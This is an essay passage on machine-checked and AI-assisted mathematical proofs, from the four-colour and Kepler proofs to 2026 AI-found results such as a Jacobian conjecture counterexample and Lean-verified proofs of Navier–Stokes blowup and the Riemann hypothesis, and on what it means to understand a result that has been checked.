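Three computer scientists, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, came closer to the question of understanding in 1979. Lipton recalls in *The Four Color Theorem* (2009) that he was at Yale when Haken presented the four-colour proof to a full room there. The three criticized a different kind of long proof, the formal verification of computer programs. According to Kallel and El Louadi's summary, they argued that a theorem becomes reliable because many people read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it, generalize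 it and use it. They also argued that verifications of programs are too long and mechanical for anyone to read, and so never go through this process or earn the same trust.

Kallel and El Louadi think that the central claim still holds despite the success of proof assistants, because only readers can make an object trustworthy. That seems too strong, since machines are now better than the social process at finding errors in a derivation. Readers missed Kempe's mistake for eleven years, and a proof assistant's kernel would have rejected his proof at once.

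The social process also does things that no kernel does. Mathematicians simplified the four-colour proof, taught it, and later generalized it to many reducible places. They could do this without reading all the cases because they could read the plan and the programs. Mathematicians can therefore still discuss and build on a proof too long to survey, if enough of it is in a form they can follow.

### The Kepler conjecture

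In 1611, Johannes Kepler wrote that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The balls in this arrangement fill a fraction π/√18 of space, or about 74%. For balls of radius 1, the conjecture follows if the number N of centres within a distance r of a fixed point always satisfies

N ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

for some constant c and every r of at least 1. Dividing by r³ turns the left side into the density, apart from effects at the boundary, and leaves an error of c/r on the right, which shrinks to zero as r grows.

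Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. In outline, it works like this:

1. Divide space into cells in such a way that the conjecture follows from a claim about one ball and its close neighbours.
2. Describe the neighbours in any counterexample to this claim by a network, and show that the network must meet a list of restrictive conditions. A computer lists every network that does.
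3. For each network, replace the geometric conditions by weaker linear ones. A computer shows that even these have no solution, so the counterexample cannot exist.

Choosing the cells took much of the effort. Hales needed cells that even out local gains in density. An obvious choice, which gives each ball the part of space closer to its centre than to any other ball's centre, does not do this. With that choice, a ball's cell can be a regular dodecahedron, which is smaller than the cells in Kepler's stacking, so a small region can be denser than the conjecture allows for space as a whole.

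The proof also needed about a thousand inequalities in up to six variables. Hales and Ferguson proved them with *interval arithmetic*, in which a program calculates with ranges that are certain to contain the true values. For example, suppose the program has to prove that x is greater than arctan x for every x from 1 to 2. Over this range, arctan x lies between 0.78 and 1.11, so x − arctan x is at least 1 − 1.11. This bound is negative, so it doesn't prove the claim. If the program splits the range at 1.5, the difference is at least 1 − 0.99 in the lower half and at least 1.5 − 1.11 in the upper half. Both bounds are positive, which proves the claim.

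Anyone can survey this two-line proof, but it does not show why the claim is true. The claim is true because x and arctan x are equal at 0 and x grows faster from there on, an argument that covers all positive x at once. The proofs of Hales's inequalities have too many pieces to read, and the pieces give no general reason why the inequalities hold.

Twelve referees worked on the proof of the Kepler conjecture for years until, in Hales's words, they "became exhausted and quit". They had checked many individual claims, found them essentially correct, and come to believe firmly in the approach. The proof appeared in full only in 2006, without the referees' complete certification, according to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015). The journal, the *Annals of Mathematics*, adopted a policy that lets referees of computer proofs examine the authors' precautions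 against error instead of every line.

### Flyspeck

Hales had meanwhile decided to do without referees. In January 2003, he announced Flyspeck, a project to check the whole proof with proof assistants, and an international team completed it in 2014. The formal proof has about half a million lines of code and took an estimated 20 person-years of work. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours, and the lists of networks and the linear conditions take less than a day each. The inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours. A second run at Radboud University in October 2014 gave identical results.

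The team corrected hundreds of small errors, and one larger one in the most technical part of the text. However, Hales and colleagues say that they did not verify the 1998 proof, because they had rewritten it. The old way of dividing space into cells was so complicated that the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and Hales feared that it would reach 1,000. In 2007, Christian Marchal introduced a simpler division, which made the argument more readable and cut the text to about 300 pages, but gave the computer more work because there were more cases and longer calculations.

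In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) explains that the list of networks was checked in Isabelle and everything else in another proof assistant, HOL Light. The statement connecting the two parts was translated by hand and is an assumption in HOL Light. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project. Kallel and El Louadi also note that the final statement allows the constant c to differ from one packing to another. This looks harmless, since the error c/r shrinks to zero for each packing either way.

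Hales also reports that the inequalities in the formal proof are completely different from those in the 1998 proof, and the current set is in no sense the best possible. If one set of a thousand inequalities can replace another, neither set is likely to be the reason the conjecture is true.

Some parts of the proof seem to explain something. One intermediate result gives each neighbour of a ball a weight, which is 1 if the two touch and falls steadily to 0 as the distance between their centres grows from 2 to 2.52. The weights never add up to more than 12. This extends the older fact that a ball can touch at most twelve others of its size, and Hales used it to settle two more open problems about packings. People could apply this result outside the proof, which they can hardly do with the list of cases.

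### Proofs without a human plan

In both of these proofs, people devised the plan and computers worked through the cases. With modern solvers, people often supply only the question.

A triple of whole numbers is Pythagorean if a² + b² = c², as with 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could say whether all the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains such a triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that they cannot. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided this way, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot.

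A computer can check a division of the first 7,824 numbers into two sets in a second. For 7,825, the solver had to rule out all 2^7825 divisions. It split the problem into a million parts and took about two days on 800 processor cores. The resulting proof fills almost 200 terabytes. Reading it would take more than 120,000 years at 3,000 characters to a page and a page a minute. The team published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild the proof, and described proofs of this kind as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view.

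They did find part of the reason. In every suitable division of the first 7,824 numbers, 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group, and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Each pair forms a Pythagorean triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't be added to either group. This explains why 7,825 fails, given where those four numbers must go, but only the computer's calculation shows that they must go there.

A solver has no information about people, so it is about as restricted as a machine can be. Its proofs are unreadable, as the dilemma for restricted AI would suggest, but its lack of information about readers may not be the cause. Heule and colleagues ask whether the theorem has a human-readable proof or whether the best possible proof is an enormous division into cases. If no short proof exists, even a machine with complete information about its readers could not provide one.

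The next case is about colouring the whole numbers from 1 upwards so that a, b and a + b never all have the same colour, where a and b may be equal. With red and blue, this is possible only up to 4. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Then 5 cannot be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. The limits for one to four colours are 1, 4, 13 and 44.

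*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) proved that the limit for five colours is 160. The proof fills more than two petabytes, ten times as much as the proof about triples. Finding it took over 14 years of processor time, and checking it with a formally verified checker took 36. Because checking the proof took more processor time than finding it, the result is not checkable in the full sense.

Heule's paper also contains an unexplained pattern. For each of the five known limits, some colouring that reaches the limit reads the same forwards and backwards, like red, blue, blue, red for the numbers 1 to 4. Nobody knows whether this pattern continues, and the two-petabyte proof doesn't help settle the question.

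### The defence of brute force

Marijn Heule and Oliver Kullmann defend such proofs in *The Science of Brute Force*, arguing that for hard questions about safety and security, knowledge matters more than understanding, provided that people can trust the answers. Solvers use the same methods to show that a chip or a railway system has no fault of a given kind. An engineer checking whether a signalling system can ever send two trains onto the same track may have little use for an elegant answer as long as it is reliable.

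They also object to the idea that a solver blindly tries everything. Suppose someone wants to colour the numbers 1 to 9 red and blue so that no two different numbers are both the same colour as their sum. There are 512 colourings. If 1 and 3 are both blue, then 2 and 4 must be red, so 6 must be blue, so 7 and 9 must be red. But 2 + 7 = 9, so these few steps rule out all 128 colourings in which 1 and 3 are blue. Six well-chosen cases like this cover all 512.

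The defence works well for the first of the two faults. A small checker can process 200 terabytes that no person could read, so the length of a proof hardly affects how far people can trust the result. Heule says in *Everything's Bigger in Texas* that a shorter proof would have been preferable.

It does less for the second, because a result that nobody understands is hard to extend. The proof about Pythagorean triples settles the question for two groups but offers no method for three. Heule and Kullmann have divided the first ten million numbers into three groups without a triple in any of them, so any point at which three groups fail must lie beyond ten million. They think it conceivable that nobody will ever know whether such a point exists.

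## What it takes to understand a result that has been checked

Even a one-line proof can leave people without a reason. The Greek mathematician Diophantus noticed that 5 and 13 are each a sum of two squares (5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2²), and so is their product, since 65 = 8² + 1² = 7² + 4². This always happens, because

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Anyone who knows school algebra can multiply out both sides of the identity and confirm that they agree. But in *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) remarks that this proof "leaves the result mysterious" and compares it with another that uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. The norm of a + bi is defined as (a + bi)(a − bi), which equals a² + b². The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares.

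The second proof also shows where the formula comes from. Multiplying 2 + i by 3 + 2i gives 4 + 7i, so 65 = 4² + 7². Multiplying 2 + i by 3 − 2i gives 8 − i, so 65 = 8² + 1². Someone who has followed this can guess that the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² also has that form, by using the square root of −2 in place of i. For example, 3 = 1² + 2·1² and 11 = 3² + 2·1², and their product is 33 = 5² + 2·2².

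In 1978, the philosopher Mark Steiner distinguished proofs that explain a theorem from proofs that only establish it. He argued that readers of an explanatory proof can see which property the theorem depends on and how the theorem would change if that property were different. The proof with norms does well by this standard. But a patient reader of the first proof could also find the formula for a² + 2b² by trial and error, so the difference is one of degree.

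### Accounts of understanding

William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) is the best-known statement of why the difference between checking a result and understanding it matters. Thurston, a geometer, held that mathematicians make progress by advancing human understanding, which a count of theorems doesn't measure. He wrote that people new to computers may print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they never really wanted the list. He thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem came from a wish to understand the proof and had little to do with doubts about it.

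Thurston was also defending his own work. As *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out, he was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had complained that he supported a major result with "beautiful but insufficient hints" and never published a full proof. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's ability should be careful about generalizing from what satisfied him. This objection seems fair, because Thurston describes an aim but gives no way to tell whether somebody else has reached it.

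Avigad's account is easier to test because it treats understanding as a set of abilities to think and reason mathematically. Other people can observe whether someone has an ability, whereas a feeling of insight may be mistaken. The account also applies to students, research communities and neural networks.

In *Understanding in mathematics*, Hamami and Morris (2024) focus on one ability, reconstructing the plan behind a proof. The reader has to work out how the author divided the main goal into smaller ones and why each choice was reasonable. Hamami and Morris quote Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people are not satisfied with checking every step and also want to know why the steps come in that order. This account is hard to apply to proofs found by machines, which may come without any plan that a person would recognize. Readers then have to devise a plan that could have led to the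 proof.

*A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) argues that whether a scientific theory counts as intelligible depends on context and can change over time. Lord Kelvin thought that people understood something in physics if they could make a mechanical model of it, a standard that physicists no longer held after quantum theory. De Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, proposes that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Whether they can do so depends partly on their skills, so a claim that nobody understands a result is partly a claim about the people who have looked at it so far.

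These accounts disagree about what understanding is, but they suggest similar evidence for it. People understand a result to the extent that they can

1. explain briefly why it holds (some writers treat understanding itself as a kind of compression);
2. predict what happens if a condition changes;
3. use the method on another problem;
4. see why they should have expected the result.

The first and last tests are easy to pass without understanding the result. People can memorize an explanation, and almost anything stops being surprising once it is familiar. Predictions and new applications are better evidence of understanding because others can check whether they are right.

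### A counterexample anyone can check

In July 2026, mathematicians received a result they could check at once but could not explain. It concerned the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem about maps whose outputs are polynomials in their inputs. The Jacobian determinant of a map at a point is the factor by which the map multiplies small volumes there, with a minus sign if it also reflects them. Where the determinant is not zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture says that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first one completely. The conjecture is true in one variable because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line.

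On July 19, Levent Alpöge, who later released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, posted a counterexample in three variables that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that point back to all three.

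A reader can check the three points by hand. At the second point, xy = −3/2 and 1 + xy = −1/2, so F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 and F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Checking the determinant takes longer, except at the origin. Near the origin the outputs are approximately z, y and 2x, so the determinant there is −2. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an Isabelle entry dated the next day, verifies all of this. It also obtains counterexamples in every higher dimension by adding variables that the map leaves unchanged.

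In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained why the formula looked like a miracle. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have degree 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all except the constant one have to be zero, which gives 1,329 equations (Tao's post gives 1,299, a slip). Tao compared them with the 120 coefficients of one polynomial of degree seven. The map consists of three polynomials, so there are 360 coefficients to choose, still far fewer than the number of equations.

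The comparison somewhat exaggerates how surprising it is that the equations have a solution. The map that sends (x, y, z) to (x + y⁷, y, z) also satisfies all 1,329 equations, since its Jacobian determinant is 1, and subtracting y⁷ from the first coordinate undoes it. Solutions are therefore easy to find, but it is surprising that one of them has no inverse.

### Tao's digestion

Tao called his post a "digestion" exercise. *Digestion* is the work of turning a correct but opaque result into one that people understand. He built on geometric explanations that others had posted, and tried to use as little algebraic geometry and as few unexplained coincidences as possible.

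His version begins with multiplication. Take a linear polynomial L = as + bt and a quadratic one Q = cs² + dst + et². Their product is the cubic

LQ = ac·s³ + (ad + bc)·s²t + (ae + bd)·st² + be·t³.

A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors. Any of the three can be L, and the product of the other two is then Q. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs (L, Q) to the same cubic, which is what a counterexample needs.

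Doubling L and halving Q also leaves the product unchanged. To remove this ambiguity, Tao requires the *resultant* of L and Q, a²e − abd + b²c, to equal 1. This change doubles the resultant, so only one version of each pair qualifies. The resultant is zero exactly when L and Q have a common root, so the condition also prevents them from sharing one. If the coefficients of L and Q change slightly, the roots of the product move slightly, and it is still clear which of them belongs to L. Nearby pairs therefore have different products.

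Finally, Tao fixes one coefficient of the cubic by requiring ad + bc = 1. The five numbers a to e now satisfy two equations, so the allowed pairs form a three-dimensional set, and three coefficients of the cubic remain free. If this set is a copy of ordinary three-dimensional space, with polynomials translating in both directions, the conjecture is false. In the variables of Alpöge's map, Tao's translation is

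a = x

b = 1 + xy

c = 1 − (3/2)xy − (1/2)x²z

d = (1/2)[y + 3xy² + xz(1 + xy)]

e = (1 + xy)²z + y²(4 + 3xy).

In the other direction, x = a, y = 2bd − ae, and z is also a polynomial in the five numbers. Alpöge's three outputs are be, 2(ae + bd) and 2ac, which are the three free coefficients of the cubic, with the last two doubled.

All 1,329 equations hold for one reason. The map sends nearby points to different places, so its determinant is never zero. Mathematicians state the conjecture over the complex numbers, where a polynomial that is never zero has to be constant, so the determinant is constant.

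The three points are also easy to explain. The output (−1/4, 0, 0) stands for the cubic s²t − t³/4, which factors as t(s − t/2)(s + t/2). The first point corresponds to L = t, the second to L = s − t/2, and the third to L = −(s + t/2).

Someone who knows this can predict how the map behaves elsewhere. For example, no input can produce a perfect cube, because L and Q would then share a root. One such cube is (s + t/3)³, whose s²t coefficient is 1, so the map never reaches the corresponding point (1/27, 2/3, 2). The output (−k², 0, 0) represents t(s − kt)(s + kt), and its inputs have x = 0, x = 1/(2k) and x = −1/(2k). As k shrinks, two roots of the cubic move together and two of the three inputs go to infinity. At k = 0, only one input remains. De Regt's criterion requires this kind of qualitative prediction, which is very hard to make from the original formulas.

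### The step Tao could not fully explain

Tao proved that the set of allowed pairs is a copy of ordinary space, but he wrote that he lacked a "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" of why. In his proof, he considers one value of a at a time. If a is not zero, b and c can be anything, and the two equations then determine d and e, so the pairs with that value of a form a plane. If a = 0, the equations become bc = 1 and b²c = 1, which force b = c = 1 and leave d and e free, so these pairs also form a plane. A further calculation shows that the planes fit together smoothly.

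Tao sorted all possible choices of coefficient into three types and found that this works for only one of them. If he had fixed ac = 1 instead, a could never be zero, so one plane would be missing and the set would not be a copy of ordinary space.

That August, Van Dobben de Bruyn (2026) gave a geometric reason in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*. The perfect cubes (ps + qt)³ form a curve in the space of cubics. Their s²t coefficient is 3p²q, which has a double zero at p = 0 and a single zero at q = 0. This means that the flat subspace of cubics with no s²t term touches the curve at p = 0 and crosses it at q = 0. The construction works exactly when the subspace touches the curve in this way. It fails for the s³ coefficient, p³, because the triple zero makes the subspace follow the curve too closely.

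The coincidence at a = 0 is a case of a more general theorem. Tao's conditions exclude the pairs for which the resultant or ad + bc is zero. For most choices of L, these two conditions exclude different quadratics, but when L = t, both exclude exactly the quadratics with c = 0. Van Dobben de Bruyn proves that, for a large family of spaces in every dimension, what remains is a copy of ordinary space when two such conditions agree in exactly one place and their degrees differ in the right way. Following the proof takes a good deal of algebraic geometry, however, so readers who share Tao's preference for elementary calculation may not find it more satisfying than his argument.

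### Other ways of understanding the same map

Some explanations are only partial. Multiplying x by any number λ, y by 1/λ and z by 1/λ² multiplies F₁, F₂ and F₃ by 1/λ², 1/λ and λ. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show that this symmetry and two conditions on the form of the polynomials together determine which terms appear in the map. They do not explain why the terms have the coefficients they do. The two extra conditions look as if they were chosen to fit the answer, but the symmetry is informative because it allows only products of xy and x²z in the determinant. Since the three outputs have degrees seven, six and four, this leaves 23 equations for the map's 16 coefficients to satisfy. It is still surprising that they can, but much less so than if there were 1,329 equations.

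Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how anyone could have found the map without AI. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) starts from the fact that no output of an invertible polynomial map can be a product of two non-constant polynomials. A counterexample could therefore include an output that factors, as F₃ = x(2 − 3xy − x²z) does. In two variables, an older theorem rules out the simplest promising candidate, x + x²y, because its degree, 3, is prime. Van den Essen therefore tries x + x²y + x³z in three variables, makes the other two outputs linear in z, and takes the simplest option at every later choice. The last unknown number comes out as −2/3, and the result is essentially Alpöge's map.

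This is close to the rational plan that Hamami and Morris ask for. It benefits from hindsight, since van den Essen got the idea of looking for an output that factors from a remark about Alpöge's F₃. It also doesn't explain why the final equations should have a solution. Tao's account explains why the determinant is constant, but not how someone would have thought of multiplying polynomials. A person could therefore have one kind of understanding of the map without the other.

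David Speyer showed on July 23 that Alpöge's map comes from sweeping out the tangent lines of a plane curve. Two tangents to a parabola pass through any point outside it, and three tangents to this curve pass through a typical point. The map that takes a tangent line and a position along it to the corresponding point of the plane is therefore three-to-one, and its determinant is zero only along the curve. Adding a third variable and changing coordinates moves the points where the determinant is zero off to infinity. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, extended this method to higher dimensions and constructed new examples in four and five variables. He proved that several of them are not earlier examples with extra variables added.

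*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that people need to understand a proof because methods "only travel through minds". Gao's work partly supports this, since by his account the main idea was his own, and it built on Speyer's picture. But Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs, so some of the work of extending the method did not depend on a human mind.

The same explanations do not let anyone predict whether a counterexample exists with two variables instead of three. Gao notes that the two-variable case remains open and that the known constructions do not address it.

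Alpöge's map was as certain on July 20 as in September, when van den Essen finished his paper, but by September people understood it far better. The formula contained no explanation and wasn't tailored to its readers, so a restricted AI could in principle have produced it. People could still make sense of it, partly because it was short enough to study by hand. They also had some help from unrestricted AI systems. According to van Dobben de Bruyn, Andy Jiang used AI to find a geometric account the day after the announcement. Van Dobben de Bruyn did not use AI for his own explanation.

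## The machine proofs of 2026 that were certified before they were understood

Alpöge's Jacobian map fits on three lines, which made it easy to study. Other machine results of 2026 were far longer, and by the time these results passed their checks, people understood some of them much better than others.

People had understood more about the disproof of the unit distance conjecture than about the other proofs. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1, nearly every point has four others at distance 1, so there are about 2n pairs. A finer grid gives more pairs. Since 65 = 8² + 1² = 7² + 4², nearly every point in a large grid with spacing 1 has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those distances into 1, which gives about 8n pairs. The number 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17 is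 a sum of two squares in four ways, so using it in place of 65 gives about 16n.

The number of pairs per point can therefore grow without limit, but in grids it grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than a grid, so that for every ε > 0 there are fewer than n^(1+ε) pairs once n is large enough. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs.

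Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month, and a digested version appeared on the day of the announcement. The mathematicians checked the proof by following its argument, so they almost certainly learned something about why it works. In the later cases, Lean checked the proofs.

### Blowup in fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

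∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is an outside force. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer in three dimensions, and its rules let the solver choose a smooth outside force.

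Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing, by hand, flows that blow up under forces that are not smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of the Courant Institute and Levent Alpöge extended this work with the help of several AI models. On August 15, they obtained a proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and a week later they had verified it in Lean. Buckmaster thought the first machine-written version was the most horrendous proof he had ever read. He and Alpöge then spent weeks trying to understand it and make it readable.

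They ran out of time after learning that OpenAI had a related result, and on September 8 they released what Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calls a hastily published version. Buckmaster apologized for the writing, but he did understand the main ideas. Gamburd recounts that Buckmaster had explained them to Terence Tao in half an hour on the telephone. Much of the plan came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, so people could follow it before the details were cleaned up.

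OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations themselves can blow up followed twelve hours later. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a 166-page written proof and a formal proof of 616,000 lines of Lean. Mathematicians were confident in the result because of the Lean check, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Gamburd wrote soon afterwards that he knew of nobody who had read all 166 pages, though he presumed somebody could.

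Reading the written version of a machine proof may not explain what Lean checked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes an October paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's formal proof does not correspond to its written one. The theorem is still proved, because Lean accepted a complete argument for it, but anyone who reads the written version is studying an argument that Lean did not check.

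### Checking the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is given by

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

when the real part of s is greater than 1, and which extends to every complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis says that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

On November 20, the day Alpöge released his proof, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how far people had digested them. According to Torres, Tao put a readable proof of Euler blowup without an outside force first, a readable but incomplete one for Navier–Stokes second, and the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that volunteers found about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the code and no comments.

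The checks went quickly all the same. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the code, and Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon did so after him. Shortly before midnight UTC, two independent kernels had accepted the whole proof, according to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the argument. The next day, the organizations behind Lean and its library certified the result. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed on November 12 for any AI-generated Lean proof:

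1. Is the formal statement right? Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
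4. Could the proof exploit a bug in the checker? Lean's kernel and several others accepted it. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

The last point matters because of that summer's kernel bugs. The volunteers also ran the kernels on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the source files could not interfere with the check.

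Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check that finished on November 21. Lean's kernel accepted every file, and nanoda accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on. Maier reported that a few of the slowest runs were still going the next morning, including the kernel stage of comparator, which Buzzard was waiting for. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero".

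Mathematicians could use the theorem at once. Thousands of published results begin by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and they no longer need the assumption. (The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.) One consequence is Robin's inequality. If σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, then

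σ(n) < e^γ · n · log log n

for every n above 5,040, where γ is about 0.577. The number 5,040 itself breaks the rule, since its divisors add up to 19,344 and the right side is about 19,237. Robin had shown that the inequality holds for all larger n exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. Volunteers joined an existing Lean proof of this fact to Alpöge's and checked the combination, without needing to know how his proof works.

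### What is known of the method

The online guide divides the argument into three parts. The first is an estimate about primes. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The quantity

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where the sum runs over n up to y, measures how far the primes up to y stray from their expected pattern. The proof combines several quantities of this kind with positive weights. It shows that the total stays below y^(1/2+δ) over whole stretches from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y and for δ as small as one likes.

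The second part connects this bound with the zeros. A zero with real part β contributes a wave to G whose height grows like y^β. If β were greater than 1/2, G would eventually break the bound in one of the stretches, so no such zero exists. The third part uses a symmetry: if s is one of the zeros in question, so is 1 − s. A zero with real part below 1/2 would therefore have a partner above 1/2, which the second part rules out, so all these zeros have real part 1/2.

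Specialists already understood the second and third parts well. The first is the hard one, and the available descriptions of it are much vaguer. Maier explains that the argument descends from a method of Stepanov, who proved a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields. Stepanov's method relies on counting repeated zeros. A nonzero polynomial has at most as many zeros as its degree, counting repeats, so if a polynomial of degree 30 has a triple zero at each of N points, then N is at most 10.

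Repeated zeros have no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating them by a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain has about √X links. miho's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a reader-submitted news item on the Czech site Root.cz, describes a related idea from Rubinstein's work, that the proof constructs objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. As a simple example, a non-zero whole number divisible by 1,000 must be at least 1,000 in size, so a limit on its size also limits how divisible it can be.

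This outlines a strategy, but it doesn't explain why so long a chain of lifts should give exactly the required bound, or let anyone predict what would happen if one link changed. A few days after the release, Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

In his announcement, Alpöge explained that there was no paper because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he considered unfit to publish. A few days later he called the figure a joke. Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages but names no source. According to *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, Alpöge apologized and said that he had not made the pages up, but that nobody should mistake them for a proper mathematical paper. He also accepted that the Lean code was full of redundant material.

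The 17-million-line proof was extremely redundant. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a Lean proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. Rubinstein ran comparator on the new proof, and six kernels accepted it after five hours. Most of the original's length therefore had nothing to do with the difficulty of the theorem. The length of a first machine proof is poor evidence that no shorter one exists, though the Pythagorean triples result may still have no short proof.

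By the end of November, several people had also tried to put the argument into ordinary mathematical language. The descriptions of the main versions below come from *After the heroes* (Rubinstein, miho and McBurnett, 2026).

| Version | Length | State |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean proof | 17 million lines | Complete and checked, without comments |
| Sernau's Lean proof | 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in a more readable edition | Complete and checked |
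| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | Leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved |
| Rubinstein's outline of the shorter proof | 45 pages | Outline only |
| Jimmie Adriazola's account | 73 pages | Lists the steps it takes on trust |
| Bartosz Naskręcki's exposition | 1,155 pages | No full independent review by people |
| The rh-lean-roadmap exposition | 1,687 pages | No full independent review by people |

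The short accounts have gaps, and nobody has independently reviewed either long account in full. AI systems also wrote much of this material. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini for his guide, and Claude drafted Adriazola's account. A kernel doesn't check the prose, so these explanations could present an argument that differs from the certified one, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper did.

On November 29, the company Axiom published an extension of the method to the zeta functions of whole families of number systems. The result is so far conditional on three published theorems. Using a method on another problem was one of the better tests of understanding in the previous section, but a group that works with AI may be able to pass it before any of its members can explain the method. The extension is therefore weaker evidence of human understanding than it would have been ten years ago.

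The Riemann proof may be hard for readers to follow partly because it draws on so many fields. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* compares five Lean proofs: the Riemann proof, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and three proofs found by people, including that of Fermat's Last Theorem. Zador mapped 35 mathematical fields by grouping about 30,000 highly cited papers. With Claude's help, he assigned each step of a proof to a field and calculated how many fields the proof effectively covers. A proof with its steps spread evenly over four fields scores 4, and one with most of its steps in a single field scores closer to 1. The Riemann proof scored 12, the highest of the five. It also had the largest share of links between steps in different fields, 29%.

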